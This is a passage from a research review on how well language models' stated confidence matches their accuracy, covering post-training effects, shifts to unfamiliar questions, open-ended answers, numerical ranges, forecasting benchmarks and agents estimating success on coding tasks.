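Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, changes calibration even when the questions stay the same, so neither difficulty nor selection can explain the change. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is an early source for the finding that base models are usually well calibrated and that post-training makes their calibration worse.

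Earlier comparisons had tested assistants only in the chat format, which marks some text as the user's and some as the model's own, so the format itself might have been to blame. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They took six models whose base and post-trained versions are both public and gave them multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured confidence by the probability of each option letter. The averages for the six models are:

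| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training caused most of the worsening in calibration, and the chat format added a little. The size of the effect varied between models. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama 3.1 model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma 3 model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting two causes. The programs that score answers during post-training tend to give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right, and training on human preferences can lead a model to give too little weight to plausible alternatives.

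This view helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable relation between accuracy and calibration across many tasks, but Michael and colleagues found a strong one. Kadavath's team mostly studied base models and read confidence from the probabilities of option letters, while Michael's team studied post-trained models and asked them to state their confidence as a number. Each result may be correct for the kind of model studied and the way confidence was measured.

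Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed a post-trained model a question with one of the four options as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply. Putting it in the model's reply raised average confidence by 16 points when they measured the probability of the word "true", by 18 when the model stated a percentage, and by 27 when it chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". The effect on stated percentages ranged from under 2 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen3 model.

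The researchers put each of the four options in the reply in turn, so the models had not chosen these answers. The effect therefore comes from how the conversation labels an answer rather than from any work the model did to reach it. A similar effect may have raised confidence on HaluEval, where Michael and colleagues told each model that the supplied answers were its own. Claude Sonnet 4's mean confidence there was 96%.

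Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it before asking for confidence, which reduced calibration error in their experiments. But three of the four options were always wrong, so a calibrated model's average confidence would have been 25%, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The same method could worsen o3's calibration on the reading test where it was already underconfident by 22 points.

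## Whether calibration survives unfamiliar questions and missing information

A model can be calibrated on a test only because of the test's mix of questions. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer, and gets 90% of history questions and 70% of maths questions right. It is calibrated on a test with equal numbers of each, but not on a test with any other mix of the two.

| Questions | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
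|---|---|---|---|
| Half history, half maths (the original test) | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| One-fifth history, four-fifths maths | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Only maths | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Law | 80% | unknown | unknown |

Adding more maths only changes the mix of familiar cases, so anyone with separate results for history and maths can calculate the 74% in advance, as 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70%. Law is a new kind of case, so reweighting those results won't show how the model does on it.

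The same cancelling happens in real language models. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) tested LLaMA-65B on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was lower for all the questions together than for most subjects separately, because overconfidence in some subjects offset underconfidence in others. In one example, five subjects together had an ECE of 0.02, while virology alone had an ECE about 3.5 times as large. Small samples inflate ECE, which may explain part of the difference, but the researchers found the same pattern in larger samples from another dataset.

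Reweighting gives the right answer for a new mix of questions if every kind of question in it also occurred in the old mix and the chance of being right on a given question hasn't changed. Afrin and Shihab (2026) set out these conditions in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* for language models that grade other models' answers. They also prove that nobody can guarantee calibration in a new domain without either an assumption of this sort or some marked answers from that domain. Suppose the law questions come from one of two courses that look identical, and the model would get 75% right on one and 25% on the other. Any confidence it states will be off by at least 25 points for one of the courses.

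The proof shows that the model's calibration on law can't be guaranteed, but the model might still be calibrated there. We need experiments to find out how often that happens.

### What happened to image and text classifiers

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known early experiments, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on photographs, newsgroup posts and online advertising data. They then tested the classifiers on photographs distorted in 16 ways at five strengths, posts from newsgroups not used in training, and partly scrambled advertising data.

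As the photographs became more distorted, accuracy fell and calibration got worse. Temperature scaling, a one-number correction, worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted photographs, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortion grew. On the scrambled advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks generally worked best, and five networks were almost as good as ten or more.

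Ovadia and colleagues also gave classifiers inputs for which no available label was correct, such as images that were not digits for a classifier of handwritten digits. Most methods still assigned high confidence to their answers.

Later results were more mixed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a large comparison from 2021, found that recent image models were well calibrated across several kinds of shift. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that some newer models became better calibrated when the images changed. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for three newer designs and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for three older ones.

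However, the newer models had started out underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of these models, was 86% accurate on the original photographs, with an ECE of 0.094. If nearly all of that error was underconfidence, its mean confidence was about 77%. If its accuracy then dropped nine points on harder photographs while its confidence stayed the same, it would look perfectly calibrated. A smaller calibration error after a shift therefore doesn't prove that a model's confidence adjusted to the shift.

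Correcting the underconfidence removes this protection. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on the original photographs to 0.016, but it raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer models, by 0.034 on the most heavily distorted photographs. A correction fitted to clear satellite images also failed on heavily clouded ones, for which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.400 before correction and 0.403 after.

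Broad training seems to improve calibration. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes in the data, such as images from a different hospital scanner. Models first trained on large, general image collections were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both before and after the change. Language models have even broader training, so results from older, narrower classifiers may make them look worse calibrated than they are.

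### Altered versions of the same questions

Developers seldom publish a language model's training text, so researchers have a hard time knowing which questions are unfamiliar to it. The clearest studies therefore compare a model's answers to two versions of the same questions.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 language models on questions in English and 13 other languages. The models return a probability for each answer option, so a program can accept answers above a confidence threshold and pass the rest to a person. For each model, the researchers chose the threshold at which 95% of accepted answers were right in English, then used the same threshold in the other languages.

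| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 points | −3.9 points | 90.6% |
| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 points | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 points | −1.3 points | 93.8% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 points | −1.8 points | 92.6% |

The models' confidence fell with the extra difficulty, but only about half as far as their accuracy. Discrimination also got slightly worse, with average AUROC falling from 0.889 to 0.867. These changes are modest on average, but in Tamil the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%.

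The real effect may be larger, because Du and colleagues had a language model translate about a fifth of the non-English questions. In all 23 of their comparisons, the models did better on such translations than on human translations of the same questions.

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) made a more drastic change in *When Confidence Fails*. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and counted the replacement as correct.

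| Model | Accuracy before and after | Mean confidence before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% → 19% | 81% → 69% | 0.040 → 0.600 |
| GPT-4o | 78% → 38% | 91% → 86% | 0.119 → 0.486 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% → 37% | 90% → 87% | 0.193 → 0.491 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% → 16% | 91% → 97% | 0.171 → 0.814 |
| Mistral 7B | 50% → 24% | 99% → 100% | 0.489 → 0.760 |

GPT-5 was the best calibrated of the five models on the original questions, but it had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than GPT-4o on the altered ones. Someone choosing between them based on the original questions could have picked the wrong one for this test, although GPT-5 still made far fewer errors with confidence above 80%.

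The researchers often removed only the right answer and left every clinical detail in place, so much of the study does not test missing clinical information. A model that knew which drug to give might reasonably reject the claim that there was too little information to decide, so the accuracy figures may understate the models' ability. Their high confidence is harder to justify, because all the other options were wrong. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar failure in 2022 when they added "none of the above" as an option. Tahermazandarani and colleagues do not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether discrimination also suffered.

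They also left the questions intact and added warnings that details might be missing. GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 82% to 84% and its confidence at about 80%. The researchers treat this steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the warnings did not make the questions harder for GPT-5, which was already slightly underconfident, so lowering its confidence would have made its calibration worse.

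Irrelevant information can also lower accuracy. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an added passage, typically 37 words long, that did not change the right answer. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

The experiment had each model rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10, in a separate request and without solving it. On average, the models rated problems with the irrelevant passage 0.18 points easier, a small and only marginally significant difference (p = 0.071). Despite its title, the experiment did not ask models how likely their answers were to be right, so it cannot show whether the match between confidence and accuracy got worse.

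They do offer a rough check on discrimination. Without the passage, models solved 67% of the problems they had rated easiest and 38% of those they had rated hardest, a difference of 29 points. With the passage, they solved 49% and 32%, a difference of 17 points, so the ratings of the original problems predicted success less well. This is partly because models had never solved many of the hardest problems, so the passage could not lower their results on those.

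### Conflicting and hidden information

Doctors often have to judge cases with conflicting evidence. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that was right every time in most conditions, with mean confidence of 75% to 85%. When there were signs of both moderate Alzheimer-type decline and depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, but its mean confidence was still 73%. It was slightly more confident when right (76%) than when wrong (70%).

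As with the newer image models, an underconfident model became less accurate while its confidence hardly changed. Here, accuracy fell enough to make the model overconfident. Nine trials are too few to estimate the size of the problem.

Someone who has no idea where a thing is hidden can still be calibrated by giving every possible place the same chance. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested whether language models would be this cautious in a chess variant. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, but players can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which piece was royal.

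Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures after giving at least a 50% probability that the piece it took was royal. It was right once. The other models did better, but with very few captures:

| Model | Captures at 50% confidence or more | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 (2%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 (14%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 (29%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with a larger token limit | 10 | 4 (40%) |
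| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 (50%) |

Once the pieces could change status, none of the methods Joshi tried reliably beat giving every piece an equal chance of being royal, not even a program with full access to the game's internal state. Flash-Lite therefore could not be expected to find the royal piece reliably, but it could have given low probabilities. Its Brier score on captures was 0.145, worse than the 0.020 for equal chances. Its confidence also barely distinguished right captures from wrong ones, since its captures were almost never right at any confidence level.

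It is less clear that hidden information caused the overconfidence. Joshi did not test the same models on ordinary questions, and Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench*, which does not involve hidden royal pieces. About 99% of Flash-Lite's excess Brier score came from its high-confidence captures, and Joshi argues that a generally overconfident model would instead do badly everywhere. But any overconfident model's excess would come mostly from its confident mistakes, because a wrong answer adds 0.49 to the Brier total at 70% confidence and only 0.0025 at 5%.

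The experiment does show why success at a task is poor evidence of calibration. In one game, Flash-Lite gave a 70% probability that the royal piece was on one square and 20% that it was on another. It then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece was the royal one.

### Where calibration held, and what it costs to restore

Some shifts made models less accurate without making them more overconfident. On the reasoning and commonsense tasks in Du and colleagues' study, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points outside English. In Malay, the models became only 0.3 points more overconfident across all tasks, a change not distinguishable from zero. Jeffan-31B-1710, the most accurate of the 25 models, became only 0.1 points more overconfident on average across the 13 languages.

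Calibration also held across the four question sets that Nakkiran and colleagues gave to base models, as long as the models answered immediately. Confidence estimates built from a base model's signals may also carry over to new questions. *BaseCal* (2026) tested a method that learns such estimates without an answer key, and found that the method's ECE differed by an average of 0.0005 between familiar and new question sets. However, gains on some sets could have offset losses on others, and the tests used trivia and other short questions.

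When calibration does not carry over to a new setting, marking some answers from that setting can restore much of it. Afrin and Shihab took corrections fitted on one kind of task, such as maths or summarization, and applied them to another. The transferred corrections did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for corrections fitted to 16 marked answers from the new task. The two kinds of correction used different formulas, so the source of the marked answers may not explain the whole difference.

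Du and colleagues needed more marked answers to set reliable thresholds. With 50 marked answers per language, 93.7% of the accepted answers were right, and with 500, 94.9% were, almost back to the 95% target. At 95% accuracy, a program could accept 85% of the models' answers in English but only 60% in Tamil, which left far more questions for a person to answer. In Tamil, the models made more mistakes and their confidence was a less reliable sign of which answers were wrong.

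## Whether calibration survives the move to open-ended answers and forecasts

Calibration scoring requires each answer to be marked right or wrong, which is rarely possible for open-ended work. Suppose a company asks a model for a plan to enter a new market, and the model reports 80% confidence in it. The plan gives good advice on pricing, makes a wrong claim about import duties and omits the main competitor. Someone would have to decide what the 80% refers to before checking it.

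### Predicting a grade for the whole answer

One solution is to have a grader mark each report from 0 to 10 and have the model give the probability that its report will get at least a 7. Each report then either passes or fails, so the usual calibration measures work.

The model should predict the chance that a plan passes rather than its expected mark. A plan certain to get 5 out of 10 has the same expected mark as one equally likely to get 0 or 10, but the second is much riskier to act on.

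Graders also disagree, so a model's measured calibration can depend on who judges its answers. Suppose 70% of qualified graders would pass each of a model's reports, and the model's stated confidence is always 70%. The model is calibrated if one randomly chosen grader judges each report, but underconfident if a majority vote of all the graders decides, because every report would then pass.

| Who decides | Reports that pass | Overconfidence |
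|---|---|---|
| One grader chosen at random | 70% | 0 points |
| The majority of three graders | 78% | −8 points |
| The majority of a very large panel | 100% | −30 points |

A tester therefore has to set the pass mark and choose the grading panel before the model states its confidence. Even then, a grade for the whole report doesn't show the reader which parts to distrust.

### Scoring each claim separately

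Another solution is to split the text into claims and score each one like a quiz answer. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to state its confidence in what it wrote, then had it write short biographies of people sampled from Wikipedia. Claude 2 then split each biography into claims, removed the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It also turned phrases like "I am fairly sure" into probabilities, using a list based on what people take such phrases to mean.

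In one biography, of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, 50% that he had designed cars for teams like Williams, Benetton and Lotus, and 90% that he had won design awards including the Loeb Award. Byrne designed cars for Ferrari and Benetton but not for McLaren, Williams or Lotus, and the Loeb Awards are for business journalism.

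If each team and the award count as separate claims, there are six. Their mean confidence is (2 × 75% + 3 × 50% + 90%) / 6 = 65%, and two of the six are right. Other ways of counting give very different scores:

| Rule for counting | Claims | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement is right only if every name in it is right | 3 | 72% | 0% | 72 points |
| Each name is a separate claim | 6 | 65% | 33% | 32 points |
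| A statement is right if any name in it is right | 3 | 72% | 67% | 5 points |

Claim-by-claim scoring also rewards vagueness, because "he worked in motor racing" is more likely to be correct than a claim that names his team. After the first stage of training, Band and colleagues' model was more accurate on biographies than a model trained specifically for accuracy, which they attribute to its making more correct but imprecise claims. This kind of scoring also gives a date of birth as much weight as a drug dose, and it ignores omissions.

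### Judging a text by the forecasts readers make from it

Band and colleagues proposed a definition of calibration that avoids splitting the text. In their example, a model writes a clinical note about a patient, and a doctor reads it. To choose a treatment, the doctor has to answer a question, such as which condition the patient has, and gives each possible answer a probability. The model is calibrated for that doctor if the doctor's resulting probabilities are calibrated. In its simplest form, this means that for every confidence level p:

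probability that the reader's top answer is right, when the reader gives it probability p = p

If doctors who read a model's notes assign a 60% probability to their top diagnosis in 100 cases, about 60 of those diagnoses should be right. A note that confidently names the wrong condition fails this test, while one that gives 60% to one condition and mentions two others may pass. A note can also fail by leaving something out, if the omission misleads the reader.

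To train a model this way, the researchers first sampled many answers to the same request and had another model summarize them, expressing confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. They trained Llama 2 7B on these summaries, then rewarded it by the log of the probability that a simulated reader of its text assigned to the true answer. Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from its texts than from those of a model trained for accuracy, with about the same accuracy. The model's calibration was comparable to that of GPT-4, which had far more knowledge.

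This is good evidence that long texts can convey calibrated confidence. But the readers were answering questions from trivia and science quizzes, so the researchers still had an answer key. The researchers also told readers to ignore what they already knew, whereas a doctor would draw on prior knowledge. And because this definition of calibration depends on the reader, the same text can be calibrated for a cautious doctor but not for a trusting one.

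### The same questions with and without answer options

Short factual questions allow a cleaner test of open-ended answers, because researchers can ask them with or without options. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, both without options and with a choice of four: the right answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini.

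The last column below adds accuracy to expected calibration error (ECE), which gives a rough upper limit on a model's mean confidence.

| Model | Correct, without → with options | ECE, without → with options | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% → 73% | 0.450 → 0.037 | 80% → 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% → 65% | 0.612 → 0.165 | 82% → 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% → 47% | 0.750 → 0.320 | 83% → 79% |
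| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% → 45% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 85% → 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% → 44% | 0.810 → 0.361 | 86% → 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% → 46% | 0.799 → 0.367 | 85% → 82% |

GPT-4o looks almost perfectly calibrated when questions come with answer options and badly overconfident when they don't, though its confidence seems to change little. Options raised the models' accuracy by 38 to 45 points, while the limit on their confidence moved by at most six points. These limits are approximate, partly because the models declined to answer 6% to 33% of the open questions. Still, the models probably state about the same confidence on almost any question, and options raised their accuracy towards that level.

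Multiple-choice options make a question easier. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and a model may recognize a name that it could not recall. One of the options is also guaranteed to be right, which is why adding "none of the above" hurt calibration so much in Anthropic's 2022 experiments.

Seeing the options can also change a model's answer, or change its confidence by introducing new rival answers. GPT-4o did better with options than without on 1,569 questions and worse on 137. *CaliDist* (2026) uses similar shifts to measure confidence. It adds plausible but irrelevant information to a question, then adjusts the model's confidence according to how much its answer and confidence change. Models tended to be less accurate on questions where these changes were larger.

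In the published version of Chhikara's study, which covers nine models and three question sets, giving models answer options cut expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 90%. Some large models became worse calibrated on easier questions. This would happen if their confidence stayed the same while their accuracy rose above it.

Language models can be well calibrated without answer options to choose from. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on SimpleQA without options when confidence was measured by agreement among a model's answers. The poor calibration in Chhikara's test was in the confidence that assistants stated on hard questions.

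### Ranges for numerical answers

The answer to many practical questions is a quantity, such as a cost or a completion date. A model can answer with a range and a confidence level, and its 90% ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time. People are much more overconfident when they give ranges than when they answer two-choice questions, and models seem to be too.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested calibration on estimation problems from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies). GPT-4o mini gave ranges at several confidence levels, and the researchers also built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer.

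| Confidence level | Model's stated ranges that contained the answer | Ranges built from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The stated ranges contained the answer about equally often at every confidence level. To explain this, Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only a slice of the possibilities it has evidence for, at a random position, and treats that slice as the whole. If the slice holds a share b of the total probability, then:

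share of ranges that contain the truth = b × confidence level

With b = 0.65, this gives 59%, 62% and 64% for the three levels, close to the observed results. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helps, because the range can never extend beyond the slice. The model's probabilities gave better results, which suggests that it had information about the other possibilities but did not use it when writing a range.

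These were small models, but newer and larger ones also do badly. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked for 95% ranges on statistics from sources including personality surveys and health data. The ranges contained the truth 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Claude Opus reached 43% and GPT-5.2 reached 20%. Larger models generally did better, but more reasoning made no significant difference overall. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, every model's 95% ranges for the size of a causal effect contained the truth less than 95% of the time. The percentages from its more realistic exam are very rough because each run had only seven such tasks.

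Models can do much better when someone else sets the range. In LifeEval, where the question fixed the margin of error, Claude Sonnet 3.7's mean confidence was within about a percentage point of the true probability. This comparison is only suggestive because the questions and models differed. Still, a user who needs to know whether a project will cost less than $2 million may do better to ask for the probability that it will than to ask for a cost range.

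Ranges are also fairly easy to correct if there are known answers to learn from. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the truth fell outside each model's ranges on one set of questions, then widened its ranges on new questions enough to contain the desired share of true answers. This "conformal" method brought the share close to the stated level for all the models. Its guarantee holds only if the new questions are of the same kind as the old ones.

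### Calibration in forecasting

Forecasting falls between a quiz and open-ended work. A well-written forecasting question has a clear outcome, as a quiz question does. But a forecast can matter a great deal, and the model cannot have memorized the answer because nobody knows it yet.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. The questions were all due to be settled after the models' training data ended. The prompt contained the question, the rules for settling it, and an instruction to be calibrated.

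| Model | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points | 32% |

Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time. The models' confidence also did little to separate correct forecasts from incorrect ones, averaging only about two to seven points higher on the correct ones. Claude's overconfidence is small enough to be due to chance.

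Nel also reports ECEs of 0.120 for Claude and 0.284 to 0.395 for the others, but the higher figures are probably exaggerated. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once. If its numbers were all probabilities of "yes", it would have predicted "yes" almost every time and been right on about 40% of the questions. It was right on 65%, so it must often have given its confidence in its own answer, even when that answer was "no". Scoring a confident, correct "no" as a confident "yes" inflates the ECE. The overconfidence figures in the table avoid most of this problem.

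*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found much better calibration on prediction-market questions. Strong models typically had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 or less and weaker ones 0.06 to 0.2, compared with 0.069 for the market's own prices. But forecasts close to 0% or 100% were common, and ECE can stay low when many outcomes are nearly certain. The models' ranking also depended on whether the researchers scored accuracy, calibration or betting returns.

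Models can predict equally well and still differ in calibration. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models with a bookmaker over the tournament's 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

### What a near-tie with expert forecasters implies

By 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best people on standard questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this result for the institute's own benchmark. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus. The difference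 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

These scores measure accuracy and calibration together. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of −0.26 is equivalent to the bots giving 69.8% to an outcome to which the professionals gave 70%. Severe overconfidence would lower the score much more. Suppose the professionals give 90% to events that happen 90% of the time, and the bots give them 99%. The bots gain 9.5 points when an event happens and lose 230 when it doesn't, an average loss of 14 points per question. The near-tie therefore suggests that the bot team is not much worse calibrated than the professionals, unless better discrimination offsets its worse calibration.

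That applies to a team of specialized bots, whose forecasts the organizers combined. Combining forecasts cancels some individual errors. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Someone who asks a chatbot for a probability should not expect the top team's calibration.

### How forecasting questions are selected

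Forecasting questions can't be selected for their surprising answers, but people still choose which questions to write. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), the site's community supplies the tournament questions, and professional forecasters answer a subset of them. In the spring 2026 season, the organizers drew that subset at random from each week's questions for the bots, with some scheduling constraints. The subset is therefore close to a representative sample of tournament questions, but not of the uncertain matters on which people need advice.

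Tournament questions must resolve soon and without dispute. In the spring season, the organizers annulled 30 of 327 questions. A tournament therefore gives little evidence about forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, such as many of those made by the Canadian intelligence analysts.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that short-term questions limit what such tests can show, and that AI forecasters rely on market prices. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. A model that copies prices from a calibrated market will look calibrated only on questions that have a market.

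Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A manager choosing between two plans needs a forecast of this kind for each, but will carry out only one, so nobody will see the outcome of the other.

Good average calibration can also hide errors in high-stakes areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

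### Whether the models that do well on quizzes also do well here

In Chhikara's test, the three OpenAI models ranked in the same order for calibration with and without answer options, with GPT-4o first and GPT-4o mini last. This is some evidence that a ranking can carry over from multiple choice to free answers. But the models also ranked in that order for accuracy, and all three seem to have had mean confidence of around 80%, so the calibration ranking may only reflect which model knew more.

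Evidence on numerical ranges and forecasts comes from separate studies, which often used different versions of a model. Among the later models tested on Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest calibration error, followed by GPT-5.2. On Nel's forecasting questions, the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 was the least overconfident of five models, but GPT-5.2 was the second most overconfident. A Claude Opus model also did better than GPT-5.2 on numerical ranges, though its 95% ranges did not contain the correct value more than half the time.

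Being good at a task does not guarantee good ranges either. In *CausalDS*, a model's overall score was only loosely related to how often its ranges contained the true value, and the highest-scoring model on the realistic exam did not have the best ranges.

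## Whether agents can tell when they will succeed at long tasks

If models have a general sense of what they know, they should be more confident about tasks they will complete than about those they will fail, and their confidence should become more accurate as they work. The two studies that test this most directly are in software engineering, where automated tests determine whether an attempt succeeded.

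### Betting on coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues first asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python problems. They switched off extended reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its estimate. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success would lead to "a very costly mistake". Every model was still overconfident, though most were somewhat more confident on the problems they solved than on the ones they failed.

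The researchers then tested whether models could use this knowledge to make money. They offered each model nine work contracts, one at a time. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The researchers showed the model the result of each contract it accepted and kept all its earlier contracts in its context.

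Barkan and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved (271) or every model had failed (193), and made each contract equally likely to be either. They ran 512 sequences, one for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable problems. With half the problems solvable:

expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable problems accepted − share of unsolvable problems accepted)

Suppose a model sorts the problems into two equal groups. It is 90% confident of solving each problem in the first group but can solve only 70% of them, and 75% confident of solving each problem in the second but can solve only 30%.

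| Contracts accepted | Solvable problems accepted | Unsolvable problems accepted | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | $0.00 |
| A random half | 50% | 50% | $0.00 |
| Only those given 90% confidence | 70% | 30% | $0.20 |
| Only the solvable ones | 100% | 0% | $0.50 |

When a success pays as much as a failure costs, an agent should accept any contract it has a better than even chance of completing. This model rates its chances as better than even on every contract, so it accepts them all and earns nothing, even though its confidence contains enough information to earn 20 cents per contract.

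The real models behaved much like this. Their decisions were sensible given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. GPT-4.1's confidence and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose, although it had become no better at telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones and its average confidence had fallen only slightly. The other models with the largest profit gains, GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models, also gained mainly by declining more often.

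A small drop in confidence can have a large effect if the model will accept only contracts well above 50%. For each model, the researchers found the cutoff that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. At the cutoff p, the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the model's profit so far and u(w) is the utility of that profit. A cutoff of 80% means that losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. By this measure every model was risk averse. Risk aversion can make up for overconfidence. For example, the invented model would earn its 20 cents with a cutoff of 80%. *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, an earlier abstract of the study, attributes the higher profits to increased risk aversion.

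The evidence that models act on their confidence is weaker than it looks. Each model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen the decision to match the number. The models also read in the prompt that a failed contract meant they had been overconfident and should be more careful, so some of their apparent learning may have been instruction-following. The experiment also does not test whether a model knows its own particular abilities, because every problem was one that either all the models or none of them could solve. A model could have done well by knowing what is hard for models in general.

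### Confidence during and after a software repair

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used longer tasks. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a Python script. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and once more after submitting its work.

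Most models' estimates did not improve as the agents became familiar with each task, although the researchers had expected them to. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first call.

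The Sonnet models' discrimination, meaning their ability to tell tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, first improved and then got worse. Their confidence initially rose faster on the tasks they went on to complete, but later their confidence on the failed ones caught up. Several Sonnet models recovered some discrimination when asked to reflect on their finished work. Models with extended reasoning did no better than those without.

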